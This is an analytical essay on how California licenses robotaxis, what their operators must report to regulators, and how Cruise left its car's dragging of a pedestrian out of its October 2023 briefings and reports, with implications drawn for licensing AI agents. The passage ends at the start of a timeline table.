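# Candor with regulators and robotaxi permits, and what it implies for licensing AI agents

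## How robotaxis are licensed and what their operators must report

A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers on demand with no human driver. The service is no longer experimental in the United States. According to *Regulating Robotaxis* (Walker Smith and Wansley, 2026), Waymo, the leading company, provides more than 400,000 trips a week. In California, companies need permits to run robotaxis, and the state can take those permits away. In October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, on the grounds that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. Cruise had not told the regulator that one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian. In November 2026 the state barred Waymo from freeways because of how its cars drove.

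Permission to operate an autonomous system can depend on how the system performs, on whether the regulator can trust the company, or on both. Governments that might license AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, face the same choice. The robotaxi cases are relevant to that choice mainly because they involve candor, which means telling a regulator all the material facts promptly and without waiting to be asked, and correcting earlier statements that prove wrong. Whether candor decided the permits is harder to establish than it appears from the Cruise story, and the answer depends a good deal on what the rules required.

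Three agencies oversee robotaxis in California. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use the state's roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry the public in them and charge fares. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not license robotaxi services, but it can collect crash reports, investigate and seek recalls. American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, whereas European regulators approve a vehicle before it goes on sale. Walker Smith and Wansley add that NHTSA finds investigations and recalls easier to use than rulemaking, so federal scrutiny tends to come after something has gone wrong.

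### The permit ladder

A company must obtain its permits in a fixed order. The DMV rewrote its part of the permit rules in April 2026, the most significant update since California first allowed driverless testing in 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

The lowest level of permit covers testing with a safety driver, who sits behind the wheel and can take over. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7* requires the company to identify its cars and drivers, certify that the drivers are competent, and show that it could pay $5 million in damages. The company must also have tested the cars under controlled conditions that resemble their "operational design domain" (the roads, weather and hours it built the system for) and have itself concluded that they are safe to test on public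 roads. The DMV confirms within ten business days that it has received the application, then reviews the contents. Members of the public may ride along, but the company may not charge them.

Since 2026, even this first application must describe the company's safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system does not pose an unreasonable risk of death or injury. Most of the description concerns the machine, but the company must also explain how it manages safety risks, investigates incidents and shares information about them with others, including the DMV. California's rules therefore already contain a little operator-based licensing, meaning permission that depends on a company's honesty, competence and safety management.

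Before testing without a driver, a company must log 50,000 autonomous miles (500,000 for heavy trucks) with a safety driver across the whole intended operating domain. It must submit its mileage, its crash reports to NHTSA, its hard-braking events, and all system failures from the past year with their causes. It must also certify that remote staff can monitor and communicate with the car, that it designed the system to obey traffic law, and that it has notified the local authorities. It must write a plan for police and firefighters dealing with the car, and its safety-driver permit must stay in force throughout.

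Deployment means operating outside a test program. According to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a company must first drive another 50,000 miles, this time under the driverless permit. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8*, the applicant again files a safety case, which the DMV may share with outside experts, along with a long list of certifications. In one of them, the company certifies that it has tested the vehicles and is satisfied that they are safe for public roads. CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) listed nearly the same certification among the original requirements, and Cruise and Waymo received their permits under that earlier version. Whoever completes a plan or report signs it under penalty of perjury.

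The DMV relies heavily on information from the company when deciding whether to approve an application. It must approve a complete application if, based on the information submitted, the testing satisfies it that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The DMV can ask for more information, and the 2026 requirements give it far more to ask about. But the applicant supplies the mileage, the failure records and the safety argument. The rules don't provide for a driving test by a state examiner, which the DMV requires of any new human driver.

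A DMV deployment permit lets a company charge for deliveries but not for rides, which require a CPUC permit. *Robotaxi to SFO?* (Jacoby and Sung, 2023) explains that the CPUC has a testing permit for carrying the public during tests and a deployment permit for charging them, and that it generally requires the matching DMV permit first. The DMV's new rules did not change the CPUC's requirements, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). As with the DMV, applicants to the CPUC certify technical capabilities, such as a safe stop after a system failure, and supply data from their own operations. But the CPUC's process is more public. In August 2023, it allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, after more than eight months in which it held hours-long hearings and considered about 40 responses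 and comments. City officials filed objections, so the commissioners had more than the companies' account to consider.

Five weeks before the Cruise crash, Jacoby and Sung also wrote that both California regulators expected prompt and transparent responses to any inquiry. This is a lawyers' description of good practice, and it falls short of candor because it covers only what a regulator thinks to ask. The DMV could punish operators for misleading it by suspending their permits.

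### Two grounds for immediate suspension

In 2023 the DMV's power over deployment permits came from section 228.20 of Title 13 of the California Code of Regulations, *Suspension or Revocation of Permit*. The DMV could act with 30 days' written notice on several grounds, including misleading information in the permit application. Under subsection (b), it could suspend a permit immediately for any of six reasons, two of which are relevant to Cruise.

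| | Misrepresentation ground, 228.20(b)(3) | Performance ground, 228.20(b)(6) |
|---|---|---|
| What the DMV must find | The company misrepresented any information related to the safety of its autonomous technology | The vehicles' performance makes them "not safe for the public's operation" |
| What it need not find | That the cars drove badly | That the company said anything false |
| What a fix would look like | Corrected statements, and some reason to believe the next ones | Changed software or hardware, with tests of the change |

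Section 228.20 does not define "misrepresented" or address intent. A false statement plainly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a company misrepresents a fact by leaving it out when nobody has asked.

The two grounds are also connected. The DMV judges performance largely from what companies give it, so a company that withholds bad footage damages both the agency's trust and its ability to tell whether the cars are safe. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cited both grounds, along with two provisions of the testing rules. The suspension did not affect Cruise's permit to test with a safety driver.

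A suspension had no fixed length. The company had to keep the affected cars off the road until the DMV verified that it had taken appropriate action to correct the deficiencies. The California Code of Regulations' *Reinstatement of Testing Permit* set the same standard for testing permits. What the standard requires is fairly clear for a braking fault but much less clear for a company that has misled its regulator, because honesty can't be checked on a test track.

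The 2026 rules keep misrepresentation almost word for word as a ground for immediate suspension, but they change the ground based on driving performance. The California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text, Article 3.8* shows that the DMV replaced the old finding that vehicles are "not safe" with "imminent hazard", which it defines as an operating condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury before anyone can finish investigating. That looks like a higher bar for immediately suspending a fleet because of its driving. Lesser dangers now fall under the 30-day procedure, which covers any good cause to find an unreasonable risk.

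The DMV can now also use the 30-day procedure when a company gives misleading information in any submission, where the old rule covered only the application, or fails to answer an information request on time. But it arguably loosened the rule on reinstatement. It used to verify that a company had corrected its deficiencies, and now it verifies that the company "has described how" it addressed them. Read literally, the rule requires only that description for a testing permit, though the DMV must still be satisfied that the problem is gone before reinstating a deployment permit.

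### What operators must report after a crash

At the federal level, NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, requires named manufacturers and operators to report crashes in which an automated driving system was in use at any point from 30 seconds before the crash to its end. They must report a crash urgently if someone dies or goes to the hospital, any vehicle involved hits a pedestrian or cyclist, an air bag deploys, or a tow truck has to remove a vehicle.

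Buchalter's *NHTSA's Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023) describes the original deadlines, which required a company to report a crash within one calendar day of receiving notice of it and to update the report at ten days. Notice meant information from any source and in any form, verified or not, so a company could not wait to finish its own investigation. These deadlines still applied, under a second amendment dated April 2023, when the Cruise car struck the pedestrian that October.

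Much of the report is a form with fixed fields, and the rest is a narrative in which the company describes what happened before, during and after the impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) lists nine fields that a company must update when it learns something materially new. One records how the car was moving before the crash, but none records how it moved afterward. If a car does something dangerous after the first impact, NHTSA learns of it from the narrative or, quite possibly, not from the report at all. A company may also claim parts of the narrative as confidential business information, in which case NHTSA sees the full text and the public sees a redacted version.

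The order comes close to requiring full candor. A company that lacks some of the facts at the deadline must report what it has and update the report later, and one that discovers an error should contact NHTSA as soon as possible. Failure to respond "timely, fully, or truthfully" can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, and up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. In a 2026 notice, NHTSA described the reports as basic information for identifying which crashes warrant follow-up. A report that omits the worst fact can therefore do harm before anyone proves it incomplete, because NHTSA may never follow up on the crash.

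The 2025 amendment, in force since June 16, relaxed the reporting timetable. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash, and they update the report in the month after they learn something materially different. Less serious crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or even with less damage if the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck something. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes the changes as significantly easing some obligations while leaving the basic structure alone. The longer deadline gives a company time to watch its own footage before describing the crash, but it also leaves the regulator uninformed for longer while the same software is still driving.

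### California's new data duties and partial restrictions

Since 2026 a company must give the DMV the full federal crash report for any reportable crash in California, on the federal timetable. If NHTSA rescinds its order, the June 2025 requirements continue to apply in the state. The DMV may also demand video and sensor data. A little oddly, the rules require each car to carry a recorder that preserves at least 30 seconds before a collision, but set no minimum for the time after it. The DMV can still request later footage if it knows to ask for it.

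Companies must now also report events that fall short of a crash. Those with testing permits file monthly reports on miles driven, system failures, cars stuck in traffic lanes and hard braking. The DMV defines hard braking as a slowdown of at least 3 meters per second at more than 5 meters per second squared, held for half a second, on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or higher. Companies in deployment report quarterly on a shorter list of items. A company with no events in a period must report that too, so failing to file a report is a violation.

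Police officers give the DMV a partly independent source of information. From July 1, 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance to the company, which must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car or hands it to the company's representative, and the DMV depends on the company to forward it. In other cases, the officer sends copies to both the company and the DMV. The DMV can also open an inquiry based on a credible report from another agency, the public or a publicly accessible platform, and require the company to identify every incident of the same type and provide the causes and video.

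The DMV can now also take steps short of suspension or revocation. It may cut the number of cars, shrink the permitted area, exclude road types or weather conditions, shorten operating hours, or require a person in the car. It must normally give 30 days' notice of these restrictions, but it can impose them immediately if there is an imminent hazard. To have them lifted, the company must submit data on how it fixed the problem. Jacoby and Sung report that the DMV had already taken such a step in August 2023, when it ordered Cruise to halve its fleet after one of the company's cars collided with a fire truck. But section 228.20 provided only for suspension and revocation, and the new rules make the intermediate steps explicit.

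### States that ask for less

Other states require much less in advance. Arizona, as Walker Smith and Wansley note, applied its existing ride-hailing rules to robotaxis instead of writing new ones. A company that wants to run driverless cars there files a plan for police encounters and a written statement that its cars meet certain conditions. Arizona has no counterpart to California's mileage thresholds or safety case. Texas required no state permit for years, but under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, commercial driverless services need authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles. A company gets it largely by certifying facts about its own cars, such as that they can obey traffic law and reach a safe stop if the system fails. The department can suspend the authorization if the cars endanger the public. NHTSA's reporting order applies in Arizona and Texas as it does in California,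 but accurate crash reports probably matter more in those two states because regulators review so little beforehand.

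## What Cruise told each regulator after the crash of October 2, 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light, threw her into the next lane and fled. A driverless Cruise car in that lane began braking a quarter of a second before reaching her, hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. Its software had misread the collision as a side impact, so the car began a pullover maneuver, an automatic move toward the curb, and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She suffered serious injuries.

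The fullest account of the next three weeks comes from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise and its parent, General Motors (GM), hired the firm on October 25, the day after the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Its report appears in Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024), with an attached engineering analysis by the consulting firm Exponent. Quinn Emanuel was working for the companies it was investigating and interviewed no regulators, so its account is strongest where it relies on messages that employees wrote at the time.

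### What Cruise knew before the briefings

The first evidence of the dragging was blood and skin on the street, which a Cruise contractor noticed two to three car lengths from where the car had come to rest. He took more than 100 photos and videos at the scene. Following instructions, he brought his phone to a Cruise facility instead of uploading them to the usual Slack channel, and they were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. Members of the remote assistance team in Arizona, which monitors the cars from a distance, had also noticed something, and one later recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps." But there is no sign that anyone at Cruise interviewed that team until October 10.

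Managers that night were working from a 14-second clip that ends before the dragging. The full 45-second, nine-pane video, which includes the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system sent no notification until 6:28, when it had finished processing the rest of the car's data.

The news spread first by chat. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, posted in the crash's Slack channel, which then had 77 employees in it. Based on data sent to the remote assistance center, he wrote that the Cruise car had stopped beside the Nissan and then driven forward another one or two car lengths. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car while it moved, Wood replied, "I believe so."

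More than 100 people joined a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m., where staff discussed the car's movement. During the meeting, the chief operating officer, Gil West, messaged six other senior leaders, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, that the car had moved one or two vehicle lengths. Vogt replied by suggesting that they simulate what a Cruise car would have done in the Nissan's position, and thought the result "might be quite powerful," according to the software engineer Dan Luu's detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. At 6:45 the senior leadership team met separately and discussed the dragging again.

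One or both of those meetings drew 109 people, plus employees in five conference rooms, and Cruise did not brief any government official until at least two hours later. Some of the people who gave the briefings still said they had not known about the dragging. Prashanthi Raman, vice president for global government affairs, is on the attendance list for the 6:00 meeting but told Quinn Emanuel that she was unaware of the dragging when she briefed the mayor's office. Jeff Bleich, chief legal officer, said he was still unaware of it after sitting through the DMV meeting.

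Ignorance is a weaker explanation for Cruise's conduct after noon. Engineers showed a chart of the car's movements to the crisis team at 12:05 p.m. and to senior leaders at 12:40 p.m., and reported that the car had dragged the pedestrian. They also asked whether to ground the fleet until Cruise had a software fix, and Vogt and West decided against it. By then Cruise had briefed NHTSA and the DMV without mentioning the dragging, and nobody called either agency back.

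### The briefings of October 3

Cruise's government affairs staff began calling and texting agencies at about 12:45 a.m., a little over three hours after the crash. The staff did not yet know about the dragging, so their first messages left it out. Cruise's conduct in meetings later that day is harder to excuse.

| Agency and time | What Cruise showed | What Cruise said about the dragging | What officials asked | When the agency got the full video |
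|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, 9:05 or 10:05 a.m. (Quinn Emanuel gives both) | The full video, twice, over a poor connection | Nothing | Nothing about the dragging | Saw it by screen share only |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | The full video, two or three times, with freezes and blackouts | Nothing | In advance: how the car moved after impact. In the meeting: whether remote staff and sensors could detect a trapped pedestrian | October 3, 1:40 p.m. |
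| DMV and California Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed | Nothing explicit | To see the video again, to understand the pedestrian's behavior | October 13, 12:19 p.m. |
| San Francisco transit, police and fire officials, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, as many as six times, without faults | Nothing until asked, then confirmed it | Whether the car moved with the woman underneath | Saw it by screen share on October 3 |
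| CPUC, phone call at about 12:30 p.m. | Nothing; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered | Nothing | Whether the car had a passenger | October 19 |

Cruise said in its defense that it expected officials to watch the video and ask about what they noticed. That defense is weak in NHTSA's case because an official had already emailed Cruise a list of topics before the meeting, including how the car moved after the impact and whether the system or remote staff could tell that a pedestrian was trapped.

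Cruise had also prepared an answer. At a planning meeting at 9:05 a.m., Alicia Fenrick, a deputy general counsel, called the movement the "biggest issue candidly" and said Cruise would need to explain it. Wood was to say that the car had detected a collision and was designed to pull over out of the lane. The team chose the full video so nobody could accuse them of "hiding the ball."

Then Wood's home internet connection failed repeatedly. During one showing, according to at least two people present, he stopped the video after the first impact to take questions and never restarted it. Neither he nor any of the five colleagues with him described the dragging. Someone remarked that a car should not move while a person is trapped under it; recollections differ on whether Wood or an NHTSA official said it first. The remark was probably about the rescue, after the car's final stop. But it could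 have led officials to believe that the car had not moved with the person under it, and nobody from Cruise corrected it.

Andrew Rubenstein, a Cruise lawyer who attended, told a colleague afterward that the meeting had gone "as well as it could," except that the video had cut out before the car started moving again. He expected questions once NHTSA had the complete file. Cruise uploaded it at 1:40 p.m., less than three hours after NHTSA sent a link for it. This is the best evidence that Cruise was not trying to hide the dragging from NHTSA, though the agency still had to find it for itself. On October 12, an NHTSA official called the company "quite upfront," according to a Cruise employee. The next day, apparently the same official told Cruise that NHTSA had learned about the dragging only from watching the video, and that this concerned many people at the agency.

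Cruise was less candid with the DMV. At 8:28 a.m. David Estrada, the senior vice president for government affairs, emailed the agency's director a summary of the crash, which Vice later published in *Cruise Exec Omitted Pedestrian Dragging In Summary of Self-Driving Car Incident*. Estrada wrote that the car had "hard-braked but was unable to stop before making impact," but did not mention that it then dragged the pedestrian. He had not attended either early meeting, but he was a member of the Slack channel where Wood had posted nearly five hours before. The team that prepared for the DMV meeting did not discuss the dragging, although two of its members, Fenrick and Wood, had discussed it at length two hours earlier.

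Just after that meeting, Fenrick and Raman compared impressions on Slack. In a message Luu transcribes, Fenrick wrote that a "bigger concern" was that "no regulator has really clued in that we moved" after running over the pedestrian. This reads more like worry than satisfaction. Fenrick, a senior lawyer, had noticed that day that the regulators did not understand the crash, but Cruise did not correct the DMV's understanding.

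The meeting with city officials at 3:30 p.m. went differently because the video played properly. A fire department official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again, and wanted to see the video again. Another official asked if the car was moving with the woman underneath it, and Cruise said yes. Two of the four Cruise employees present were seeing the full video for the first time, and one compared the second movement to a "jolt of lightning." Cruise didn't volunteer the dragging here either, but it answered the questions directly.

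Cruise briefed the CPUC only by phone. Jose Alvarado, the Cruise manager who dealt with the commission, spoke to an analyst, Ashlyn Kong, using approved talking points that left out the dragging. Alvarado said he offered to play the full video and Kong declined. In *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*, Kong swore that Alvarado neither showed nor offered any video. Cruise's account has some support, because Raman wrote in a document comment on October 10, before the dispute began, that "we offered but did not screen share."

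The CPUC sent a formal request for information on October 5. Cruise answered on October 19, the last day allowed, as it usually did. It provided the full video, but in its written summary it said only that the car had tried to pull out of the lane and omitted that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

### What the DMV saw

The DMV says the footage it watched on October 3 ended with the car's first stop. On the day of the suspension, a Cruise spokesperson told Vice that the company had shown the DMV the full video and "played it multiple times." Several Cruise employees who attended the meeting also remembered the full video being played, others could not recall, and one agreed with the DMV.

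The records do not settle what Wood showed at the meeting. The agenda linked to a 12-second clip that Wood had made overnight, at Raman's request, which ends before the Cruise car hits the woman. Cruise's security staff established that Wood had the full video on his computer and shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but they did not establish which file he played. Wood checked his media player's history and found only the full video. Minutes after the meeting he apologized to Raman for "bandwidth issues," which fits the claim that he played a video and it played badly.

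On October 10, the DMV wrote to Cruise to request footage from all nine cameras, running from a minute before the impact until police had the car disabled. Cruise did not send it by the deadline and asked to present it on screen first. On October 13, it showed a nine-minute recording in six panes, without the low front cameras that showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. An official reportedly said, "This is not the video we saw, where is the 9 camera view?" Cruise uploaded the full video that day. The remark is consistent with either side's account of what the DMV had seen ten days earlier. It sounds like an admission that the DMV had seen the full video, but according to Luu's notes, the 12-second and 14-second clips also had nine panes.

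At the city meeting, officials saw a clean copy of the video and asked about the second movement almost at once. If the DMV and Highway Patrol officials saw the same footage more than once, it is odd that none of them asked about it. Some Cruise employees suggested that these officials had looked away in shock, which is possible, but it seems more likely that they never saw a watchable version of the video's end.

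Quinn Emanuel roughly agreed, finding that Cruise probably played or tried to play the full video, but that there was a "significant likelihood" that the officials could not see the dragging. It concluded that the argument over which file was played did not matter because nobody from Cruise told the officials about the dragging. That is right about candor, but the choice of file does matter for intent, since a decision to show the DMV the short clip after the full one was available would look a lot like concealment.

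On October 16, at a meeting about other business, a DMV representative told Cruise it had misled the agency. A Highway Patrol official said the company had an "affirmative duty" to tell regulators things they had not asked about. One DMV official reportedly told Alvarado that evening that he believed Cruise about the video, but that the DMV had missed the end of it because Cruise had not gone over that part in detail. The DMV later said it had learned of the second movement from another government agency. The dragging had been public since October 6, when Forbes reported it.

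### The written reports to NHTSA

Technical faults cannot explain why the written reports omitted the dragging. The instructions for NHTSA's crash report form call for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details" in the narrative, so the dragging belonged there.

A paralegal who said he knew nothing of the dragging drafted the 1-day report on the morning of October 3. Fenrick and the communications director had to approve it. Colleagues suggested several changes, including saying that the Nissan had "deflected" the woman into the Cruise car's path, instead of "launching" her, and that she had first passed "completely" through the car's lane. They also cut a line saying the car was undamaged. No one raised the dragging, though Fenrick had called it the biggest issue that same morning. Cruise filed the report at 2:37 p.m. without mentioning the dragging, about an hour after uploading a video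 that showed it.

The paralegal had authority to decide alone whether the 10-day report needed any updates. He asked on Slack whether there was news of the incident and "in particular, any status on the ped?" A colleague who dealt with the police answered "Unfortunately no," meaning only that he had no news of the woman's condition. The paralegal took this as the answer to both questions, checked the incident database, and refiled the old narrative, stating that there were no updates. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2024) dates this filing to October 11, five days after the Forbes article.

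Prompted by a conversation with GM, Bleich asked for the earlier reports and told staff that the next one had to be "complete and accurate." Rubenstein thought it could leave out the dragging, because Cruise was about to describe it in a recall notice. GM pressed again, and the November 3 report stated that the car had tried to pull over, "pulling the individual forward, rather than remaining stationary." NHTSA counts this report, a month after the crash, as the first time Cruise reported the dragging under the Standing General Order.

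Some employees told Quinn Emanuel that they had understood the narrative to cover only the collision. The form asks for post-crash details, so this reading is strained, and the employee who had set up Cruise's reporting system, who was on vacation that week, did not share it. In late October another employee submitted a question for a company meeting, asking why Cruise had left out the movement and suggesting that the omission must have been deliberate. Rubenstein drafted a reply, which was never used, saying that the report was meant to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred and that Cruise had already shown the agency the full video, although he had told a colleague on October 3 that the video cut out.

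### The press statement Cruise left uncorrected

Cruise had a legitimate complaint when it began dealing with reporters. Early coverage blamed its car for the crash without mentioning the Nissan, and the fire department's statement also left the Nissan out. At 12:16 a.m. the communications team drafted background points for journalists, including that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian." At 12:53 Cruise published a statement that blamed the other driver. According to Quinn Emanuel, the people who wrote the background points and the statement did not yet know that the car had dragged the pedestrian.

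At the 6:45 a.m. leadership meeting, Cruise's leaders knew the company's statement was incomplete and considered correcting it. One participant recalled the conclusion that Cruise "would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement." An employee said the mood was leaning against sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner." The communications team kept giving out the "complete stop" line well into the afternoon, and outlets including CNBC, ABC News Digital and Forbes published it. The team also kept showing reporters a 21-second video that ends just before the Cruise car hits the woman.

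Aaron McLear, the vice president for communications, reasoned that Cruise had told its regulators everything and had "no obligation to share anything with the press." But Cruise had not told everything to at least two of them, the DMV and the CPUC. A company that has said nothing to the press might have no such obligation, but Cruise had already given reporters a false account. When a Forbes reporter asked on October 5 whether the car had dragged the woman, Cruise chose not to answer, to avoid another round of coverage. It dropped the "complete stop" claim only on October 13, when a lawyer wrote, "I don't think we can say this."

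Cruise described the dragging publicly on October 24, in a blog post published 21 minutes after the suspension. In it, Cruise also claimed to have "proactively shared information" with the DMV, CPUC and NHTSA shortly after the crash, "including the full video." The CPUC had received that video five days before the post, in response to a formal request. The commission cited the post when it accused Cruise of making misleading public comments, SFist reported in *State Commission Alleges That Cruise Withheld Evidence, Misled Public* (2023).

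### Why nobody mentioned the dragging

Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" in every briefing. It had handled earlier incidents this way, by playing a recording and answering whatever officials asked. This method depends on the recording playing, and it leaves the regulator to find the important fact. It also gives the company no reason to follow up, because a meeting without difficult questions feels like a success. Two people told Quinn Emanuel that an employee left the DMV meeting relieved that nobody had asked, and one of them recalled the employee using words like "we dodged a bullet."

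Cruise's leaders focused on the Nissan's role in the crash. Raman wrote that Cruise was "under siege," and Estrada wanted to release what he called an "exonerating video." At 1:06 a.m. Vogt cut a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan hitting the woman, and Estrada proposed opening the regulators' briefings with it, followed by the wider scene. Two of Estrada's colleagues argued for longer footage, and there is no evidence that Cruise showed officials the clip. But the talking points still focused on the Nissan and left out what the Cruise car did next. David Welch (2024), citing people at the company, reported in *GM admits to 'numerous' failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* that Vogt had told staff to stand up to regulators the way Elon Musk does.

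No one at Cruise was in charge of briefing the regulators. More than 200 people joined the online "war room" at some point, and at least one employee said Cruise had abandoned its incident playbook because it was "too manually intensive." Wood, an engineer joining from home, was the only person who attended all four video meetings. Cruise never brought the briefing teams together to compare notes, which would have shown that only the city officials had asked about the dragging. Vogt and West disbanded the crisis team that evening.

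Luu thinks the conduct that Quinn Emanuel condemned is "not only normal in tech, but probably more transparent and above board" than conduct at most large technology companies, and looks shocking because people are judging it by the standards of safety-critical industries. Luu offers no comparison cases, so this is only an informed impression. A former autonomous-vehicle executive told Luu that companies get good at handling incidents by dealing with many small ones, and get "terrible" at it if they can cover up the small ones until a big one happens. There is slight evidence of this in NHTSA's order. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports, it amended four of them, all for low-speed crashes, to add details about the incident and its automated system. If Luu is right about the industry, a regulator cannot assume that a software company knows what candor requires, and would do better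 to spell it out in the rules.

### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise set out to mislead them. It argued mainly that concealment would have made no sense, because Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and played it for city officials the same afternoon, so it could hardly have expected to keep the dragging from the DMV. The firm accepted that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV missed the dragging, but reasoned that their relief did not prove they had planned to hide it.

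That is persuasive about the morning of October 3. It is less persuasive about the following days, when employees who knew that the DMV had missed the dragging did not tell the agency. Cruise could have knowingly left a false impression uncorrected without having planned to create it.

Gaps in the investigation limit any finding about intent. Cruise laid off nearly a quarter of its staff in December 2023, during the review, and some former employees and contractors then declined interviews or did not respond. They included four contractors who had been at the scene and the two remote assistance workers who had noticed the car moving. The firm was also still reading documents when it published its report, and it reserved the right to change its conclusions.

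Bryant Walker Smith, the legal scholar who co-wrote *Regulating Robotaxis*, raised other objections in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*. He pointed out that GM was a client of Quinn Emanuel and that the firm's report contains almost nothing about GM's part in events. The report credits GM with urging Cruise to disclose the dragging to NHTSA but names no one at GM and quotes no messages. He also criticized Cruise for blacking out much of Exponent's analysis, including the number of exterior views the car's cameras capture. Smith thought Cruise's worst conduct was toward the public. He argued that its deception of reporters became intentional at some point, and that Quinn Emanuel had the details to support this but wrote a milder conclusion than they warranted. He also objected to the firm's advice that Cruise should "restore" trust, because being trusted is different from being trustworthy,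 and Cruise had yet to show that it was trustworthy.

Cruise later admitted more about the written report than its lawyers had found. In November 2024, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the company accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation of the crash. This admission is hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding. Cruise's January 2024 blog post applied that finding to the oral briefings of October 3, whereas the criminal charge concerned a written report. But Quinn Emanuel had not limited its conclusion to the briefings, and it had attributed the omission from the 1-day report to a paralegal's lack of knowledge and little oversight by lawyers. Companies sometimes admit things in a settlement that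 prosecutors might have struggled to prove at trial. Even so, the admission deserves more weight than the earlier finding, because Cruise made it against its own interest and after a federal criminal investigation.

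## Why California suspended Cruise, and what the omission cost it

On October 24, 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing in separate orders. In both, it gave the car's behavior and Cruise's silence about the dragging as separate reasons, without ranking them.

### What the DMV wrote

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), which covers deployment, lists the cars' performance as its first ground. The DMV reasoned that the pullover maneuver had increased the pedestrian's risk of further injury and may have injured her further. It inferred that Cruise's cars "may lack the ability to respond in a safe and appropriate manner" when a pedestrian is involved. It cited no other crash and did not criticize the car for the initial collision.

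"May lack" is cautious wording, given that the rule requires the DMV to determine that the vehicles are not safe. The agency was more open about its uncertainty in the testing order. Cruise's car had been operating under the deployment permit that night, so the California DMV (2023) had to justify also stopping the driverless test cars. It argued that the test cars might have the same fault, and that running them was an unreasonable risk until it could decide whether they were safe. In effect, Cruise had to show that its cars were safe before they could return.

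The DMV based its misrepresentation ground on Cruise's failure on October 3 to disclose the pullover maneuver, which it wrote had made it harder for the agency to evaluate the cars. The DMV did not allege intent or identify a false statement. Section 228.20 leaves it unclear whether a company can misrepresent a fact by staying silent, but the DMV decided that it can. The rule the DMV used for the testing permit fits Cruise's silence better because it covers any "act or omission" that makes testing unreasonably risky.

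Cruise disputed the DMV's claim that the footage it saw on October 3 had ended at the car's first stop. But the DMV based its finding of misrepresentation on Cruise's failure to disclose the maneuver that followed, and Cruise later conceded that nobody had explained it. In messages that Luu transcribes, David Estrada, who ran government affairs, wrote that Cruise would stand by its account of the video "if it's a fight." Jeff Bleich, the chief legal officer, replied that this would be difficult because nobody would trust the word of Cruise employees, and suggested bringing in an outside firm. Estrada agreed. He expected sworn statements and data to disprove the DMV's claim, which he called "a big overreach." He said the DMV's director had already stopped making it and was arguing instead that Cruise should have highlighted the maneuver. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the next day.

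Cruise had five days to request a hearing on the deployment permit and 60 days on the testing permit, but a request would not pause either suspension. The DMV would not consider reinstatement until Cruise answered eight requests, which are listed in a footnote to the Quinn Emanuel report that Cruise (2024) released. Five concerned the car and Cruise's safety work, including the root cause of the crash and proof that Cruise had tested its changes. In two requests about candor, the DMV asked why Cruise had not initially shared complete, unedited data and what procedures it had changed to make sure it would in future. Cruise could answer those two on paper, whereas it had to test its software changes. The last request was for everything Cruise had given NHTSA.

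The DMV let Cruise keep its permit to test with a safety driver. That fits a suspension over the cars' performance better than one over misrepresentation, since a driver could have stopped the car from pulling away. If the DMV had considered Cruise too dishonest to supervise, it would have had less reason to let the company keep testing in traffic. Cruise later chose to pause its supervised and manual driving as well.

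### How the car came to drag the pedestrian

The engineering evidence, most of it from Exponent's analysis for Cruise, supports the DMV on the pullover. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, combined Exponent's findings with Quinn Emanuel's into a single timeline. The table is based on that timeline, published in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024).

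| Seconds before (−) or after (+) impact | What happened |
|---|---|
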